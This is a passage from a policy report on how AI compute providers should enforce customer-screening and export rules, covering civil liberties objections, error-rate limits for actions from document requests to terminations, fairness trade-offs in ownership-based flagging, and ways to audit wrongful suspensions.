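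Industry groups disagree. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other trade associations objected that providers lack ready access to information about their customers' AI training. The software trade group BSA told Commerce that know-your-customer rules could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models, which is close to Egan and Heim's view. A safe harbour would serve both customers and security better if it rewarded providers for good checks and fair reviews rather than for sending a fixed number of emails.

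### Objections from civil liberties groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that companies deep in the internet's infrastructure should not police content except in rare cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and dozens of other groups joined it in signing Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*. A social network can remove one post, but a cloud provider may only be able to cut off a whole site or account. The people who lose the service often have no relationship with the provider, so they get no notice and have nobody to appeal to. Changing providers can be expensive, and it does not help if all of them face the same pressure.

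The groups also warn that a government can take over a power that a company created for another purpose. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, withdrew its services from a neo-Nazi site and then reported a sharp rise in demands from authoritarian governments to do the same to human rights groups.

The statement is about speech, and not all of it applies to AI chips. A data centre has a contract and contact details for each customer, so it can give notice, and it can reduce a customer's chips without closing the account. But it can't see the pharmacies that rely on the Warsaw firm, just as a web host can't see a website's readers. The warning about new uses also applies. Once providers can look up every customer's owners and cut off service on request, a government can put that system to new uses just by changing the list of forbidden owners. Protect the Stack gives an example close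 to the ownership test, in which AWS blocked Iranian users because of what the groups consider an overly broad application of US sanctions.

Providers also have to store what they collect. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* objected that the 2024 proposal would create large collections of personal data. Hackers could steal this data, which would work against the rule's goal of improving cybersecurity.

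The civil liberties position is weakest when a customer really is training something dangerous and only the provider can stop it in time. EFF's "rare cases" allow for stepping in then, but a provider has to know which cases qualify. In another article, EFF says the main concern is people losing their voice online with little or no recourse, and adds that what counts as infrastructure may depend on the resources of the person cut off. By that reasoning, a start-up that can't afford to move needs more protection than a developer with three cloud contracts.

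### Why one error rate cannot fit every action

All four groups would tolerate some mistakes, but they would never agree on how many. There is also good reason not to set a single limit for all mistakes, because an unnecessary request for documents does much less harm than a wrongful termination.

Suppose a government decides that each kind of action may cost innocent customers $1 million a year in total. The next table applies that cap to the 1,980 innocent companies among the 2,000 large customers in the earlier example. The losses for a capacity limit and a suspension are the Warsaw firm's, and the other two are guesses.

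| Action | Loss per mistake | Mistakes allowed per year | Share of innocent customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | $2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Capacity limit | $7,500 | 133 | 6.7% |
| Suspension | $760,000 | 1.3 | 0.07% |
| Termination | $5 million | 0.2, or one every five years | 0.01% |

The tolerable error rate for document requests is about 2,500 times the rate for terminations. The rate for terminations should probably be even lower, because a company that loses $5 million may close, while 2,500 companies that lose $2,000 each will barely notice.

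The $1 million should also depend on what the enforcement prevents. It is far too much for catching companies that update their address late, but very little for stopping a serious attack. A government that fears a catastrophe could reasonably allow more mistaken suspensions, as long as suspension would help prevent one and a milder measure would not.

A higher error rate can be legitimate when enforcement actions are reversible, but an action should count as reversed only once the customer's product works again. In Railway's case, that took hours longer than restoring the account.

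A low error rate also doesn't give a wrongly suspended company a reason for its suspension. The company can fairly ask someone to look at its evidence, however accurate the system is on average, so a provider cannot use that accuracy as a substitute for an appeal.

### When groups of customers differ

An error rate is an average, and the mistakes may fall mostly on one group. Researchers studied this problem mathematically while debating software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all be met when one group reoffends more often than another.

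The result follows from the formula for precision. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, as before:

f = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × d

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and detection rate, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a provider is looking for customers who secretly pass computing power to a foreign military. Say that 10% of customers with Chinese owners do this and 1% of other customers do. Both figures are invented, and are surely far too high. The provider could design its check in three ways:

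| What is equal | Group | Violators caught | Innocent customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and false positive rates | Chinese-owned | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| | Other | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Detection rate and precision | Chinese-owned | 90% | 11% | 48% |
| | Other | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| False positive rate and precision | Chinese-owned | 8% | 1% | 48% |
| | Other | 90% | 1% | 48% |

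Under the first design, flags on the other customers are wrong much more often. Under the second, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent Chinese-owned company is 11 times as likely to be flagged. Under the third, flags are equally reliable and innocent customers are equally likely to be flagged, but the design misses 92% of the violators in the group that has the most.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves a similar result for software that gives each person a probability. Such scores are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the customers with a score of 20% are violators, in each group separately. The scores in a group then add up to its number of violators. Let x be the average score of innocent customers and y the average score of violators. In a group with base rate b:

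(1 − b) × x + b × y = b

which rearranges to:

x = (1 − y) × b ÷ (1 − b)

To be fair, the software should have the same x and the same y for both groups. But if the base rate, b, differs between the groups, that is possible only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the software never makes a mistake. Short of that, a better algorithm can reduce the conflict but not remove it.

How far this applies to compute depends on what the provider is checking. Under the November rule, ownership is part of the legal test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The test may be unfair, but a provider that applies it correctly makes no error. The trade-off matters when a provider uses nationality as a clue to something else, such as a hidden owner or a military tie. An engineer's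 birthplace or a director's old university post would then make many innocent companies look more suspicious.

The cost rule for suspensions encourages providers to use such clues, because if Chinese-owned customers break the AI rules more often, Chinese ownership makes any one customer more likely to be a violator. A Chinese-owned company could then lose its servers over evidence that would not have been enough to suspend a Dutch-owned competitor.

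For suspensions and terminations, it seems better to hold the false positive rate equal, because that is the risk an innocent customer faces. A provider could use ownership to decide whom to ask for documents, but require the same evidence about a company's own conduct before suspending any customer. This approach would miss some violators that a purely statistical rule would catch. A government that finds this too risky should say so in the rule, where people can challenge it, instead of leaving it to a provider's software settings.

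Providers also can't observe how often each group of customers actually breaks the rules. If they investigate Chinese-owned customers ten times as often as others, they will find more violations among them even if both groups behave alike, and the next version of the software may be trained to treat that difference as real. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a monitoring design that partly protects against this. The software does not restrict accounts by itself, a person reviews every action against a customer, and the operator regularly compares error rates between groups such as rural and urban users. A data centre could compare its error rates by customers' country of ownership.

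### Standards for each action

The table below is this report's own synthesis and does not appear in any law or proposal. Its deadlines are judgements that may prove wrong. The appeal deadline is how long the provider has to decide after the customer replies.

| Action | Evidence needed | Review by a person | Appeal deadline | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | A specific question about the customer | Afterwards, for a sample | 5 working days | Share of requests that find nothing wrong, by ownership group |
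| Capacity limit | A flag that a named fact supports | Within 6 hours after | 24 hours | Share of limits on innocent customers, and hours they last |
| Report to the government | Facts that an employee has checked against a second source | Before | 5 working days to correct an error, if the customer may know of the report | Share of sampled reports with a serious factual error |
| Suspension | A violation is more likely than not, and a milder measure would not prevent the harm | Before, or within 24 hours after in an emergency | 24 hours | Share of suspensions that were wrong, and hours until the product works again |
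| Termination | Clear proof of a serious or repeated violation, which the customer has had a chance to answer | Before, by someone new to the case | 30 days, with the account still open | Share of terminations that were wrong, after review of every case |

A provider can't take back a report, so a report needs more checking than a capacity limit. In an emergency, a provider could suspend on weaker evidence than the table requires, as long as the possible harm is grave and the suspension expires automatically.

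Reading a customer's files or logs is a separate intrusion and needs its own standard. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a system that would keep and inspect particular logs only after a high-precision signal of a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. It cautions that dangerous use may look like ordinary heavy use, in which case no such signal would exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that researchers must establish false positive rates for power monitoring before regulators base decisions on it. Until then, a power reading might justify requesting documents but not suspending a customer.

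A data centre can't follow these standards where the law gives it no choice, for example when it has no licence to serve a covered company above the threshold. Small data centres might need to share a second reviewer with other companies.

### Measuring mistakes without waiting for appeals

The last column of the table is useful only if someone can count the mistakes, and most of them don't come to light through appeals. A provider can learn more by reviewing a random sample of its past decisions, including those that no customer appealed. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen suspensions were wrong, the true share is probably between about 3% and 8%. The sample should also include cases in which the provider took no action, because they show how many violators it missed.

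The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) asked for something similar for security reasons. The group wanted broader enforcement and complained that the proposed rule would check whether providers had good written policies but not whether they followed them. It proposed that each provider send Commerce a small random sample of real customer cases every year. Those cases could also show where a provider had been too harsh.

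A second reviewer may not know whether the original decision was correct either. She needs new evidence, and getting it may mean calling a customer who left a year ago and no longer wants to help.

Test accounts avoid that problem, because the tester knows the right answer. A regulator could invent two companies that are identical except for a director's nationality, apply for service in both names, and see which one the provider questions. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue in *The Scored Society* that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, and test accounts would be one way to do it.

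But creating a convincing fake customer is expensive. Renting 760 H100s costs about $2.7 million a month, and a cheaper account would not face the same checks. The tester would also need legal permission to submit false documents. Measuring rare errors takes many tests. If a provider flags none of 300 innocent test companies, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, and confirming the 0.07% rate for suspensions would take more than 4,000 test companies. Feeding invented files directly into the provider's software is much cheaper, but it doesn't test the staff.

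Outside auditors can look for causes that no single customer would see, as Citron's inquisitorial model requires. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers send usage totals to accredited auditors, who could also examine a sample of suspensions. But an auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one who works for an export control agency may care only about missed violators. Customers may also object to more strangers reading their ownership records. A regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fee on all providers, and instruct them to report both wrongful suspensions and missed violators.

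Published counts of suspensions and terminations would let outsiders compare providers. To be useful, they need to separate the two, give the grounds and the customer's country of ownership, and include the number of customers checked. If a data centre has only three suspensions a year, publishing its figures could reveal who the customers were, so regulators might have to combine figures from several companies or delay publication.

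Providers can also improve their reported figures without treating customers any better. They might record a suspension as a "capacity limit" of zero chips, or let the contract of a customer they have doubts about expire instead of terminating it. If regulators punish every mistake that a provider reports, its reviewers will soon find fewer because they will look less carefully. It would be safer to penalise providers for failing to look for errors or to correct the ones they find.
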